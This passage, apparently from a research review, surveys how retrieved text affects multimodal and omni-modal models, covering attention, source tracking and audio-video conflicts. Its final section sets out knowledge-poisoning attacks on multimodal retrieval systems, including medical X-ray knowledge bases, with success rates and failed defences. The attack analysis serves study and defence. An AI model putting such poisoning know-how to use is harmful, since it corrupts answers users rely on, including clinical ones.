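| SkySenseGPT | 24.8 | 23.6 | 25.6 | 19.4 |
| EarthDial | 6.5 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

BAIR is the only method that helped every model, but MS-PoE did slightly better on MedGemma and much better on EarthDial. According to Jung and Wang, MS-PoE doesn't restore the mass or sharpness of attention to the image, so lost attention can't be the whole cause of recorruption in those models. Shortening the text also raised both satellite models above their accuracy without text, to 70.0% and 94.4%.

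### Too little attention to the image, or to the text?

A few months earlier, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2026) had reached a similar diagnosis in *When RAG Hurts*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. (This is a different group from the Zhao and colleagues who put misleading captions before reasoning models.) *When RAG Hurts* gives a cleaner example of recorruption. On Encyclopedic-VQA, each model received the passage on which the question was based. Accuracy rose sharply, from 17.6% to 53.9% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, but the models got some questions wrong that they had answered correctly without the passage. So recorruption can happen even when the prompt contains no false documents.

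Zhao and colleagues describe two effects, which they call attention distraction. First, adding relevant text lowered the share of last-layer attention on the image by 12.1% to 41.1%, depending on the model, though a longer prompt tends to lower this share in any case. Second, the remaining attention moved from the part of the image that the question was about to the background or other objects. They showed this shift in example heat maps but did not measure it across the whole dataset. It was visible only after they removed sinks, which are image tokens that get heavy attention whatever the question is.

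In *Boosting Knowledge Utilization in Multimodal Large Language Models via Adaptive Logits Fusion*, An and colleagues (2025) had argued nearly the opposite, that models underuse retrieved text, partly because their attention favours the image. Their method, ALFAR, shifts attention from the image to the text and blends the model's predictions with and without the text. They reported large gains over earlier methods.

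The underlying measurements may not conflict. By Zhao and colleagues' description, An and colleagues compared image tokens with the answer-bearing text tokens in early layers, while Zhao and colleagues looked at the last layer. *ReGround* (2026) reports from earlier work that attention to the image is concentrated in early layers and declines in deeper ones, so a model could favour the image at first and the text later. *Look on Demand* (2026) reports that text tokens had scores about 2.5 times as high as image tokens on average. This ratio by itself is weak evidence against An and colleagues, because adding a constant to every score would change it without changing any attention weights.

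The accounts differ on which change should help. Zhao and colleagues tested both remedies on four models and three datasets. Compared with ordinary retrieval, ALFAR raised accuracy in five of the twelve comparisons, lowered it in six and left it unchanged in one. Their own method, MAD-RAG, raised it in all twelve, by up to 9.2 points. LLaVA-1.5-7B got some questions right without text but wrong with it. MAD-RAG corrected 74.7% of these on OK-VQA, 70.2% on Encyclopedic-VQA and 44.4% on InfoSeek. Zhao and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, but their results suggest that shifting attention toward the text, as ALFAR does, is not a dependable fix.

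They don't show that lost attention to the image was the cause, because MAD-RAG changes two things. It puts the question in the prompt twice, once after the image and once after the text. Each token can take in information only from tokens before it, so the first copy of the question has access to the image alone and the second to everything. MAD-RAG then mixes the two copies' attention outputs at each layer, usually half and half. Zhao and colleagues separated these steps on OK-VQA (accuracy in percent):

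| Prompt | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Image, question, text | 65.5 | 63.8 |
| Image, text, question | 68.2 | 61.9 |
| Image, question, text, question | 69.7 | 63.9 |
| The same, with attention mixing | 70.2 | 64.9 |

Repeating the question produced 4.2 of the 4.8 points gained for LLaVA. For Qwen, it produced almost no gain, and the mixing added about one point. Repeating the question may improve a model's use of the text as much as its use of the image, because in the ordinary prompt the question's tokens come before the text and take in no information from it. MAD-RAG's largest gain came on Encyclopedic-VQA, where LLaVA could answer few of the questions without the passage. Better use of the text, which An and colleagues intended, could explain part of that gain.

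MAD-RAG sometimes turned a right answer into a wrong one. In the examples Zhao and colleagues examined, the model had attended to the wrong part of the image from the start and taken its right answer from the text. It could still give that answer when they removed the image. Restoring attention to an image helps only if the model can read the image reasonably well.

Sending less text could help more than either remedy. On InfoSeek, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 9.9% of questions correctly when given five passages from an ordinary CLIP search, and 21.2% with MAD-RAG added. With a single passage and no remedy, it answered 24.2% correctly.

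### Does the model keep track of where a fact came from?

Another possible cause is that the model mixes up its sources and reports something from the text as part of the image. In *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026) study a model's ability to track and report which input a piece of information came from, which they call source-modality monitoring. Their earlier probes had found the content of both the image and the caption inside the models, but had not shown how a model connects a word like "image" or "caption" with the right content.

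One study paired each photograph with a caption of an entirely different scene and asked eleven open models either what was in the image or what was in the caption. It measured selectivity, which is the share of valid answers that report the requested source minus the share that report the other source. Selectivity runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored close to 1. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones, and only InstructBLIP-7B scored below zero. Another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, classified the answers and agreed with human judges on 88 out of 100.

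Many models' prompts contain markers, such as special tokens before and after the image and the word "Caption:" before the text. Hua and colleagues removed these markers or swapped them between the image and the caption. If the models relied only on markers, removing them should bring selectivity to zero, and swapping them should reverse it. In the three models they tested this way, selectivity fell in both cases but stayed well above zero, because the models could still tell the sources apart by their content. Image tokens and text tokens differ so much that a simple classifier separated them almost perfectly before the language model had processed either.

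Without the markers, the models still reported the image reliably, but their accuracy in reporting the caption fell to about chance. Qwen2.5-VL-32B hardly needed the marker when Hua and colleagues called the text "text" in the question, but depended on it heavily when they called it a "document". So if the instructions in a retrieval pipeline refer to "the document" or "the caption", a label with the same word should go in front of it.

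Two further experiments changed the models' internal states. In the first, the researchers recorded the states of the image and caption tokens with the markers in place, then removed the markers and put the recorded states back. In Gemma and Qwen, selectivity for captions recovered from near zero to about 0.6. Information from the markers had therefore spread to the surrounding tokens and affected the answer from there.

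In the second, they trained small vectors to make the model report the wrong source and added them to the internal states at the markers or at the content tokens. At the markers in Qwen's early and middle layers, this pushed selectivity close to −1. The vectors were much less effective in later layers, and in Gemma they worked only in the early layers. Vectors at the first or last token of the prompt also caused many mix-ups in two of the three models, though vectors at the markers usually had the strongest effect. The altered models often wrote broken sentences, so the vectors disrupted more than source tracking.

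These experiments are causal, but they show how to induce a mix-up, and recorruption may arise differently. The captions described unrelated scenes, so the two sources were easy to tell apart, whereas a radiology report and its X-ray have the same subject. Jung and Wang's prompts also ask for an answer and leave the model to combine the sources, so a model could correctly track where each fact came from and still weigh the facts badly.

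### What attention maps can establish

An attention map shows where the weight goes, but not what information travels with it or whether that information affects the answer. Information about the image also spreads into the text tokens as the layers mix them, as *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains. *ReGround* cites evidence that the question's tokens come to hold a compressed description of the whole image. A token in a late layer can therefore get visual information from the question while giving the image tokens hardly any weight. Both studies of retrieved text measured attention at points where this could have happened.

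The position of a bright spot on a heat map is also uncertain evidence. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) warns that the vision encoder may already have mixed information between patches, so removing some image tokens may not remove what they depict. In its tests, removing the whole image brought every model down to near chance. A model's attention to the image can therefore drop sharply while the model still uses the image.

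Disabling a component gives firmer evidence. In examples from *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026), a small group of heads accounted for most of the attention to the object that a phrase described, and masking them made the model draw its box in the wrong place. This shows that particular heads matter for finding an object, but the test involved no retrieved text. An equivalent test for recorruption would show whether restoring those heads alone brings back the right answers.

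It is also possible to measure how a model weighs its inputs without looking at attention. Basavaraj R M and Chandel used false documents and recorded how strongly a model preferred the document's claim to the image's answer in four conditions: with the image alone, with the document and a blank grey image, with both, and with neither. They took the last as the baseline and fitted

shift with both = w_I · shift from the image + w_T · shift from the text

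where each shift is a change in log-odds. An ideal observer that treats the two as independent evidence has both weights equal to 1. If the image alone shifts the log-odds by 3 toward its answer and the document alone by 2 toward its claim, the image should win by 1.

All four models gave both sources less weight than the ideal. The ratio w_T/w_I was 1.32 and 1.23 for the two LLaVA models, which overweighted the text relative to the image. It was 0.94 for Qwen2-VL and 0.68 for InternVL3, which underweighted the text relative to the image. Because the documents were false, these results can't settle what happens with accurate ones, but they count against a general rule that text crowds out the image. They also allow that a model that follows a clear document over a blurred photograph may be weighing the evidence sensibly, a possibility that attention maps miss.

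Most of this evidence comes from small open models. Researchers need access to a model's internals to record or change its attention, and the models whose sizes Jung and Wang report have at most 8 billion parameters. Hua and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion. When Zhao and colleagues tried MAD-RAG on a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, it raised scores by 0.9 to 2.6 points, less than it had for LLaVA. Accurate text has also lowered accuracy in three commercial models, but outsiders can't inspect their attention to see whether the same changes occur.

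## What changes when the pipeline also takes audio and video?

A video can come with a transcript from a speech recognizer, subtitles from the uploader, lettering that OCR reads off the frames, and a title and description from the web page. Researchers call models that take video, sound and text together omni-modal. Some systems receive the sound only as text. GPT-4o mini, for example, has no audio input, so *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) gave it a companion model's written description of each recording. Omni-modal models can also receive speech as audio, so a false statement may reach them as sound, as a transcript, or as both.

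### Replacing one stream at a time

Al Nazi and colleagues chose 27 things, such as a barking dog, that people can recognize by sight, by sound or from a written description. People identified them 93% to 95% of the time from any one of these streams alone. Each question asks for a fact about the thing and has five options: the right answer, three answers that would be right for other things, and an option to abstain. The researchers then replaced one, two or all three streams with material about something else. Each of the 255 questions appears with eight combinations of original and replaced streams in two sets of recordings (real and AI-generated), for a total of 4,080 cases.

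The table shows accuracy in percent on the AI-generated recordings. In the last row, the right response is nearly always to abstain.

| Streams left intact | Average of ten models | VideoLLaMA2 | Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video, sound and text | 90.0 | 91.0 | 89.8 |
| Video and text | 89.3 | 89.4 | 90.2 |
| Sound and text | 83.9 | 83.9 | 82.4 |
| Video and sound | 70.5 | 78.0 | 62.0 |
| Text only | 79.6 | 78.8 | 80.0 |
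| Video only | 68.7 | 74.5 | 65.5 |
| Sound only | 36.4 | 51.4 | 10.2 |
| None | 52.6 | 16.1 | 81.8 |

To compare models with different starting scores, the researchers divide each loss by the score with all streams intact:

normalised fall = (accuracy with all intact − accuracy with one replaced) / accuracy with all intact

Replacing the text gives (90.0 − 70.5) / 90.0, or 22%. The mean fall was 7% for video and at most 1% for sound.

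When the researchers replaced one stream, average accuracy fell by 8.8 points, and models abstained on 10.0% of questions, up from 4.1%. Abstentions therefore made up about two-thirds of the additional errors, and a user can at least see when a model abstains.

Al Nazi and colleagues also tested two Qwen3-Omni models without answer options and report the same order of reliance. Replacing the text alone still lowered accuracy the most, by about 20 points. But when only the text was right and the other two streams were wrong, accuracy was between 0.8% and 4.3%, the lowest of the three conditions with one correct stream. If these models simply followed text, they should have done best there. A list of answer options can help a model tell which of three conflicting streams a question is about, but these models had no such clue. The written descriptions were also full narrative passages, which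 the researchers acknowledge may have been richer than the other inputs.

### Dividing the credit among three inputs

Measuring a stream's contribution by replacing it can give too low an estimate if another stream supplies the same information. The Shapley value, from game theory, addresses this by averaging the stream's contribution over every order in which the streams could be added.

Suppose all three streams start out wrong and we restore them one at a time. There are six possible orders, and in each we note how much accuracy rises when the text is restored. For VideoLLaMA2, the table above gives:

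- text first (two orders): 78.8 − 16.1 = 62.7
- text after video, before sound: 89.4 − 74.5 = 14.9
- text after sound, before video: 83.9 − 51.4 = 32.5
- text last (two orders): 91.0 − 78.0 = 13.0

The average for text is (2 · 62.7 + 14.9 + 32.5 + 2 · 13.0) / 6, or 33.1 points. The same calculation gives 28.0 for video and 13.7 for sound. The three values add up to the rise from 16.1% to 91.0%, and text accounts for 44% of it.

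Text had the largest Shapley value in all ten models. Al Nazi and colleagues put its share at 44% to 64% in the three models where sound has a positive value (VideoLLaMA2, Phi-4 and Uni-MoE-2). They give no share for the other seven, since percentage shares make little sense when one part is negative.

The negative values for sound look worse than they are. Gemini 2.0's is −24 points, and nearly all of it comes from one comparison. When every stream was wrong, the model abstained and was usually right to. When only the sound was right, it should have answered, but its accuracy was 10.2%, which is 71.6 points lower. The measure gives this comparison a weight of one third, so the drop accounts for 23.9 of the 24 points. The three models with positive values for sound also did worst when every stream was wrong, so the measure partly reflects how readily a model abstains. The researchers call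 sound "actively detrimental" in most models, but replacing the sound alone made almost no difference to accuracy.

### Long text and swapped soundtracks

*Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (Chen, Chakka and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark called MMA-Bench. (These are not the Chen and colleagues who built the retrieval system described earlier.) The benchmark starts with 658 short YouTube clips in which a visible object makes the sound, and adds a copy of each with the soundtrack of a different event. Every clip comes with one question about what the video shows and another about what it sounds like.

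When the researchers swapped the clips' soundtracks, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and VideoLLaMA2 lost roughly 15% to 25% of their accuracy on both the question about the picture and the one about the sound. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and PandaGPT answered the picture question as well as before, but their accuracy on the sound question fell to between 1% and 4%. This problem would not show up with ordinary clips, because a model can guess the sound from the picture. When the researchers muted the clips, Gemini still named the missing sound 59.2% of the time.

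A false caption as short as "Vehicle" also lowered accuracy substantially in all four models. Qwen2.5-Omni and PandaGPT lost more accuracy from the false caption than from a swapped soundtrack.

Chen and colleagues then added 10,000 tokens of random text to prompts whose picture and sound agreed. Accuracy fell by roughly 15% to 20% in Qwen2.5-Omni and VideoLLaMA2, and by a similar amount in Gemini. PandaGPT could not take a prompt that long. In the tests on photographs, short irrelevant passages had lowered accuracy by at most about three points. Length matters more for video because a transcript of an hour of speech can easily reach 10,000 tokens, although a real transcript, unlike the random text, is about the recording.

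### False statements in speech

In *C3PO* (Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues, 2026), the question is the only written text, and misleading statements are spoken. The benchmark has more than 3,300 items built from 25 task templates. Some items require a model to combine information from several inputs, and others contain a deliberate contradiction. People answered 88.6% of the items correctly, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 73.2% correctly. Another Gemini model generated the items, which may have favoured the Gemini family.

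Across ten models, 86% to 95% of failures came from committing to one input and ignoring the others. Which input dominated depended on the task. In the hardest template, a video shows what caused an event while a voice confidently blames something else, and the models averaged 5.5%. In the easiest, the audio also contradicts the video, but the models averaged 61.6%. (Elsewhere the paper gives 33% and 92% for these templates, so the gap is more dependable than the levels.)

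Mukherjee and colleagues point to two differences between the easier and harder items. The easier items include an explicit disclaimer, such as a statement that a ruler is only illustrative, and a still image that can settle the disagreement. The harder items have neither, so the model must work out the cause from the video and reject what a confident voice says. Because the two differences occur together, the comparison can't show which matters more. A disclaimer inside a false caption also helped models that were given photographs.

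The researchers also found that some models gave about 90% of their attention to text. That text was only the question and the formatting around it, so a high share doesn't show that a model is misled by a false document.

### Transcripts of clips without speech

A speech recognizer can also produce text when nobody is speaking. In *Reading Between the Frames of Multimodal Drivelology*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied 1,000 social-media videos whose apparent nonsense has a hidden point, such as a joke or satire. (They are not the group behind the smart-glasses benchmark.) Whisper large-v3, a widely used recognizer, produced transcripts for 54 of the 138 clips that annotators had marked as having no speech. Of these transcripts, 43 were stock phrases such as "Thank you for watching", and 11 repeated the same words over and over.

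An invented "Thank you for watching" is irrelevant text that may do little harm on most questions. But it would mislead a model that has to say whether anyone speaks, and a reader with only the transcript could not tell it from a real sign-off. Wang and colleagues left the invented text in their pipeline because using the annotations to remove it would have made the pipeline look better than it is.

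The pipeline passed the transcript and the on-screen text to Qwen3-Omni without any video or sound. A judge model scored its explanations of the clips at 4.00 out of 12 on average, compared with 4.98 when Qwen3-Omni received the clips themselves. The pipeline kept 86% of the full-clip score when the point of the clip was in the speech, but 28% on the 37 clips that needed both the on-screen text and the picture. With the transcript alone, explanations of clips whose point was in the on-screen text scored −0.39, because the model made up an interpretation and lost points for it. A model given an accurate transcript can therefore still invent an answer when the point of the clip is not in the speech.

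### When sound and video mislead

In *When Audio and Video Mislead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the usual test. They gave three open models the correct transcript of a remark and the conversation before it, and asked which emotion the speaker was expressing. They kept the transcript fixed but replaced the sound and video with those of a remark from another conversation. The table shows the models' accuracy in percent on two collections of conversations.

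| Collection | Model | Transcript only | With matching sound and video | With unrelated sound and video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELD | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 61.9 | 62.8 | 58.2 |
| | Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 36.6 | 36.6 | 33.0 |
| | MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 43.1 | 44.5 | 41.6 |
| IEMOCAP | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 49.8 | 50.4 | 45.4 |
| | Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 46.3 | 49.2 | 43.0 |
| | MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 45.1 | 47.8 | 46.0 |

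Kim and colleagues repeated the replacement with three random pairings. Accuracy was lower than with matching sound and video in all 18 comparisons. The models may have done worse only because they lost useful evidence, so the transcript alone is a fairer baseline. Qwen and Baichuan were less accurate with unrelated recordings than with the transcript alone. MiniCPM did slightly better on IEMOCAP with unrelated recordings than with none, although most of this advantage lost statistical significance when the researchers counted failed outputs as errors.

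As with irrelevant captions, the drop in accuracy understates the effect. On MELD, replacing the soundtracks with unrelated recordings changed 41.8% of Baichuan's answers but lowered its accuracy by less than four points. The replacements contained another person's words, so part of the harm may come from a conflict between those words and the transcript. The effect of the words can't be separated from that of the tone of voice in this study.

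### Which findings about images carry over?

Models that take sound and video don't generally prefer text to pictures. *Beyond Text-Dominance* (Yan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gave ten omni-modal models an image, a sound and a one-sentence text from three unrelated categories, and asked what the example was mainly about. Eight models chose the image more than half the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it in 72% of cases and the text in 7%. The other two, including Qwen3-Omni, chose the text 52% of the time. None of these answers is wrong, so the test measures preference, not error. The short texts and still images may also explain why the result differs from that of Al Nazi and colleagues, who used longer passages and video. As with photographs, whether text or images win out depends on the model and the task.

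The finding that false text is harmless unless it supports a wrong option applies less well to pipelines that also take audio and video. The replaced descriptions in Al Nazi and colleagues' test probably seldom supported any of the options, because annotators rarely found a tie even when two streams were wrong. Yet replacing the description lowered the score by 19.5 points. The option to abstain, which the earlier image test lacked, probably explains part of the difference.

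Text has a more consistent advantage over sound. When Yan and colleagues paired a text with a sound, all ten models chose the text more often. *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026) tested four models that answered 77% to 97% of questions correctly from audio alone. All four sometimes followed a text that contradicted the audio, and they did this far more often than they followed a text that contradicted another text. The paper concludes that the models process audio well enough but give it too little weight relative to text.

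Relying on text over audio matters most for information that a transcript leaves out. In *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026), six audio models followed the text in 78% of cases where it conflicted with the recording about emotional tone, the speaker's identity or sarcasm. Adding even a word-perfect transcript could therefore make a model less likely to use vocal cues in the recording.

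## What can someone do who can plant text in the source?

Most of the people who could poison a knowledge base by planting false entries in it are ordinary contributors. Anyone can edit an open encyclopedia, sellers describe their own products, and uploaders caption their own photographs. Edemacu and Shokri also include people who tag public images or contribute to community-run datasets. None of them needs access to the system that answers the questions, but how much they would need to know about it varies between studies.

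Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoned-MRAG*, studied users who send a photograph with a question. Ha, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *MM-POISONRAG*, studied users who type a question and get images and captions fetched for them. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, asked what an attacker can do without knowing the questions. (They are not the group that had GPT-3 answer questions from captions.)

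| Study | Knows the questions? | Knows the system? | Planted entries | Knowledge base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Yes, and has the user's photograph | The retriever, or nothing | 5 per question | 481,782 or 335,135 image-text pairs |
| Ha and colleagues, one question | Yes | The retriever, or nothing | 1 per question | Images and captions that belong to the benchmark questions |
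| Ha and colleagues, all questions | Yes | The retriever, or every model | 5 or 1 in total | The same |
| Edemacu and Shokri | Yes | Nothing | 1 per question | Images and captions from the same two benchmarks |
| Yang and colleagues | No, but has a sample of the knowledge base | The retriever's image encoder, or only its outputs | 40 in total | More than 4,000 entries |

The last figure follows because the 40 planted entries make up less than 1% of the knowledge base. Nearly all of these attacks use planted claims (false statements that a model may take as evidence) rather than planted instructions (commands addressed to the model).

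### Two conditions for success

Liu and colleagues set out two conditions that a planted entry has to meet. It must match the question better than the true entries do, so that the retriever returns it. The generator must then give the attacker's answer when it has the entry in its prompt. So, approximately,

success = P(retrieved) · P(followed if retrieved)

Ha and colleagues provide figures for an example. On MMQA, a benchmark of questions about images, text and tables, their system passed one entry to LLaVA. When the attacker knew the retriever, the planted entry ranked first for 88.8% of the questions and the true one for 8.8%. LLaVA gave the attacker's answer to 56.8% of the questions. Dividing 0.568 by 0.888 gives 0.64, so LLaVA followed the planted entry about 64% of the time when it received it:

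0.888 · 0.64 ≈ 0.568

When the attacker knew nothing about the retriever, the planted entry ranked first for only 36.0% of the questions and the true one for 53.6%. LLaVA gave the attacker's answer 22.4% of the time, so it again followed about 62% of the planted entries it received. Knowing the retriever therefore made the attack two and a half times as successful, almost entirely because the planted entry ranked first more often. The formula leaves out cases where a model gives the attacker's answer without having seen the planted entry, which happened 4.8% of the time in a control test where the retriever never returned the planted text.

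The first condition is hard to meet by accident. Liu and colleagues also added false pairs not tailored to the question, which produced the attacker's answer only 2% of the time on the larger knowledge base. When they instead used text containing commands to the model, the retriever never returned it and the success rate was zero. The second condition is easier to meet because the planted text supports one particular wrong answer, as option-redirecting text does.

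### When planted entries fill the prompt

Liu and colleagues tested two versions of the attack on eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2 90B, using 50 questions each from the InfoSeek and OVEN collections. In the mismatched version, the attacker knows nothing about the retriever, and the planted picture doesn't fit its text. In the matched version, the attacker has to know the retriever, but the picture and text agree, which would help the entry get past a human moderator.

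On average, the mismatched version produced the attacker's answer for 98% of the InfoSeek questions and 94% of the OVEN questions, and the matched version did so for 90% and 86%. Correct answers on InfoSeek fell from 94% to 2% with the mismatched version and 6% with the matched version. Success rates hardly differed between models, ranging from 96% to 100% for the mismatched version on InfoSeek.

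These rates depend on how many entries the attacker plants and how many the retriever returns. Here the attacker had planted five and the retriever returned three, so the planted entries could fill every place and leave nothing true in the prompt. Many of the questions also need knowledge that the photograph doesn't show, so the models had little to check the text against. When the retriever returned more entries than the attacker had planted, the matched version succeeded much less often, although the mismatched version still succeeded more than 80% of the time. With ten planted entries, both versions kept their high success rates.

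One defence test deleted duplicate images. This left only one planted entry per question in the mismatched version, because all five entries for each question shared an image. With that single entry, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still gave the attacker's answer to 54% of the InfoSeek questions and 78% of the OVEN questions.

The retrieval score in this test, 33% on both collections, is probably the share of the three retrieved places that planted entries took. It seems unlikely to be how often the retriever returned a planted entry, because the attack succeeded more often than that. If so, the remaining planted entry took one place for nearly every question, and the success rates of 54% and 78% are roughly how often the model followed a planted entry when it was retrieved with two other entries.

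### Attacks on one question and on all questions

The one-question attack in Ha and colleagues' study makes a system give a wrong answer chosen by the attacker instead of the right one. They tested it on 125 questions from MMQA and 1,261 from WebQA, a similar benchmark whose questions often need two images. LLaVA and Qwen-VL-Chat, both now old models, reranked the retrieved results and wrote the answers. The researchers kept only questions that both models got wrong without retrieval, so the models had no correct knowledge that could contradict the planted text.

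Reranking made this attack more successful when the attacker knew nothing about the retriever. The planted entry ranked first 36.0% of the time without reranking, 55.2% when LLaVA reranked five candidates using their images and captions, and 68.8% when Qwen-VL-Chat did. A reranker rates an entry written for the question as very relevant. When the attacker knew the retriever, reranking lowered the rate from 88.8% to about 75%.

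On WebQA, the retriever returned 99.8% of the planted entries, but LLaVA gave the attacker's answer only 23.0% of the time. Ha and colleagues suggest that a true entry beside the planted one helped the model recover. That can't explain much of the gap, because the system retrieved only 10.9% of the true entries, so at most about a fifth of the questions had one in the prompt. LLaVA also answered only 26.0% of these questions correctly before the attack, which suggests that the questions are hard or the scoring is strict. Either would also lower the attacker's score.

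The all-questions attack is meant to make the system useless. When an attacker who knew the retriever planted five entries, the true entry ranked first for 1.6% of MMQA questions, down from 83.2%, and LLaVA's accuracy fell from 59.2% to 8.8%. An attacker who knew every model in the pipeline needed only one entry, which reduced accuracy on WebQA to between 0% and 0.6% and made "sorry" the usual answer.

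This second version is fragile. When one model did the reranking and another wrote the answers, a single entry lowered accuracy on MMQA by less than five points. Entries made for one retriever also worked less well on others, whereas entries for the one-question attack also worked on two other retrievers. An operator would also notice if the system apologised to everyone, but a single wrong product recommendation could go unnoticed for a long time because average accuracy would barely change.

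### Changing only the metadata

Edemacu and Shokri tested an attack, MM-MEPA, that changes only the text attached to images. The attacker knows neither the retriever nor the generator.

The experiments used 230 MMQA questions and 2,511 WebQA questions, four retrievers (CLIP, FLAVA, OpenCLIP and SigLIP) and two generators (BLIP-2 and LLaVA). The attack's highest success rate was 91.6%, for SigLIP and BLIP-2 on MMQA. SigLIP was unusually easy to attack because it had ranked the true entry first for only 15.2% of the questions before the attack. With the other three retrievers, the success rate on MMQA ranged from 36.6% to 53.0%.

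Even these rates are probably too high. The researchers count an attack as successful if the model's answer appears anywhere in the planted caption, which can happen by chance when the answer is a single common word. With CLIP and BLIP-2 on MMQA, the reported success rate was 50.0%, but the retriever returned the planted caption for only 40.4% of the questions. With SigLIP and BLIP-2 on WebQA, the figures were 25.4% and 11.4%, so more than half of the counted successes came from prompts without the planted caption.

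The large loss of accuracy is better evidence. With CLIP and LLaVA, accuracy fell from 59.6% to 41.3% on MMQA and from 38.3% to 7.9% on WebQA. On WebQA, CLIP returned the planted caption for 89.1% of the questions and true evidence for 52.8%. Both must have been in the prompt for at least 41.9% of the questions, and LLaVA still failed to give the right answer to most of those.

Ha and colleagues had concluded the opposite, that false text alone is not enough. In one control test, they paired false captions with the true images. The retriever ranked these entries first for 43.2% of the questions, but LLaVA gave the attacker's answer no more often than it did without them. The retrieval results differ because Ha and colleagues' retriever compared questions with images only, so a caption could not improve an entry's rank, whereas the scoring that Edemacu and Shokri assume also counts the caption.

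It doesn't explain why LLaVA ignored the false captions in the earlier study and was misled in the later one. The earlier result is also hard to reconcile with the test in which LLaVA-NeXT-7B mostly followed corrupted text over a photograph. Perhaps some of the captions in the later study contained invented background that no image could disprove. An operator would be unwise to rely on the earlier result.

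### When the attacker does not know the questions

An attacker can often guess that someone will ask who designed a building, but not which X-ray a hospital will take next week. Yang and colleagues assume that the attacker has no access to the questions, the generator's internals or the retrieved entries, but does have a sample of the knowledge base, which they say people can obtain by querying such a system. They planted 40 image-report pairs containing false but clinically plausible statements.

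Chest X-rays look alike, so a few typical images can lie close to many others in the retriever's embedding space. On one X-ray collection with CLIP as the retriever, a planted entry ranked first for 32.6% of the questions and was among the top five for 75.9%. A planted entry would have been among the top five for about 5% of the questions if the retriever had returned planted entries no more often than others.

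The researchers tested five generators (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and LLaVA-Med) on X-rays and images of tissue samples. On average, performance fell by 8.78% compared with retrieval from a clean knowledge base. That average includes many questions for which the retriever never returned a planted entry. The table shows some of the results with CLIP, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

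| Questions | Model | No retrieval | Clean retrieval | Under attack | Planted entry first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, IU-XRay | GPT-4o | 67.4 | 89.6 | 77.9 | 61.5 |
| | GPT-5 | 88.3 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 87.4 |
| Multiple choice, MIMIC-CXR | GPT-4o | 58.0 | 69.6 | 60.0 | 34.6 |
| | GPT-5 | 74.7 | 81.2 | 70.3 | 44.4 |

GPT-4o still scored higher with retrieval from the poisoned knowledge base than with no retrieval, but GPT-5 scored lower with it on the multiple-choice questions. Whenever a planted entry came first, both models scored lower than they did without retrieval. The clean scores are averages over several retrievers and the last column covers only some of the questions, so small differences mean little. In a few cases, such as Gemini on the yes/no questions, a model scored higher under attack than with clean retrieval.

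Yang and colleagues also asked two doctoral students in medicine to find the false reports in a pool of 200. Their average F1 score, which combines the share of false reports they found with the share of reports they flagged that were actually false, was 0.09 when 1% of the reports were false and 0.49 when 10% were. The students saw only the text, and a plausible false report can be detected only by comparing it with its X-ray, so these scores show that text-only review works badly.

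### How the defences did

All four studies tested existing defences. The table shows the ones Liu and colleagues tried, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the generator in the main tests. Success rates and accuracy are percentages. The last column shows accuracy without an attack, where the study reports it.

| Defence | Collection | Success, mismatched version | Success, matched version | Accuracy without attack |
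|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording the question | InfoSeek | 98 → 95 | 94 → 74 | |
| | OVEN | 96 → 95 | 88 → 87 | |
| Deleting duplicate images | InfoSeek | 98 → 54 | 94 → 94 | |
| | OVEN | 96 → 78 | 88 → 88 | |
| Searching with the image alone | InfoSeek | 100 → 85 | 95 → 60 | 95 → 35 |
| Searching with the question text alone | InfoSeek | 100 → 40 | 95 → 75 | 95 → 15 |
| Searching with each and merging the results | InfoSeek | 100 → 85 | 95 → 65 | 95 → 60 |
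| Cleaning every image with a generative model | OVEN | 96 → 92 | 88 → 22 | 82 → 70 |

No defence works well against both versions. Deleting duplicates takes few resources and stops most of the mismatched entries from reaching the prompt, but an attacker who used five different pictures would get round it. The changes to the search reduce accuracy by more than most operators would accept, and Liu and colleagues tested them on only 20 questions. Cleaning the 335,135 images of OVEN took about 23 hours on four high-end graphics processors.

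Rewording the question worked no better as a defense in other tests. It lowered the success rate of Ha and colleagues' one-question attack from 56.8% to 51.2% when the attacker knew the retriever, and MM-MEPA's highest success rate from 91.6% to 87.1%. Text planted for one wording of a question evidently works for other wordings too, so the attacker needn't predict the user's exact words.

Ha and colleagues tried to detect the planted entries with a check for tampered images and a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. They set both thresholds high enough that no clean example would be flagged, and neither method caught any planted entries. With lower thresholds, the perplexity filter flagged about a third of the clean examples and no larger share of the planted ones.

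A filter that compares each image with its caption also caught nothing. A detector that combined text and image signals caught 10.4% of the entries planted without knowledge of the retriever and at most 4% of those planted for the all-questions attack. That 4% is below the 5% of clean entries that the detector's threshold was meant to flag.

Comparing an image with its caption fails to expose false captions because a false caption can describe the right bird and get only its wing colour wrong. Edemacu and Shokri found that the similarity scores of true and false captions overlapped almost completely.

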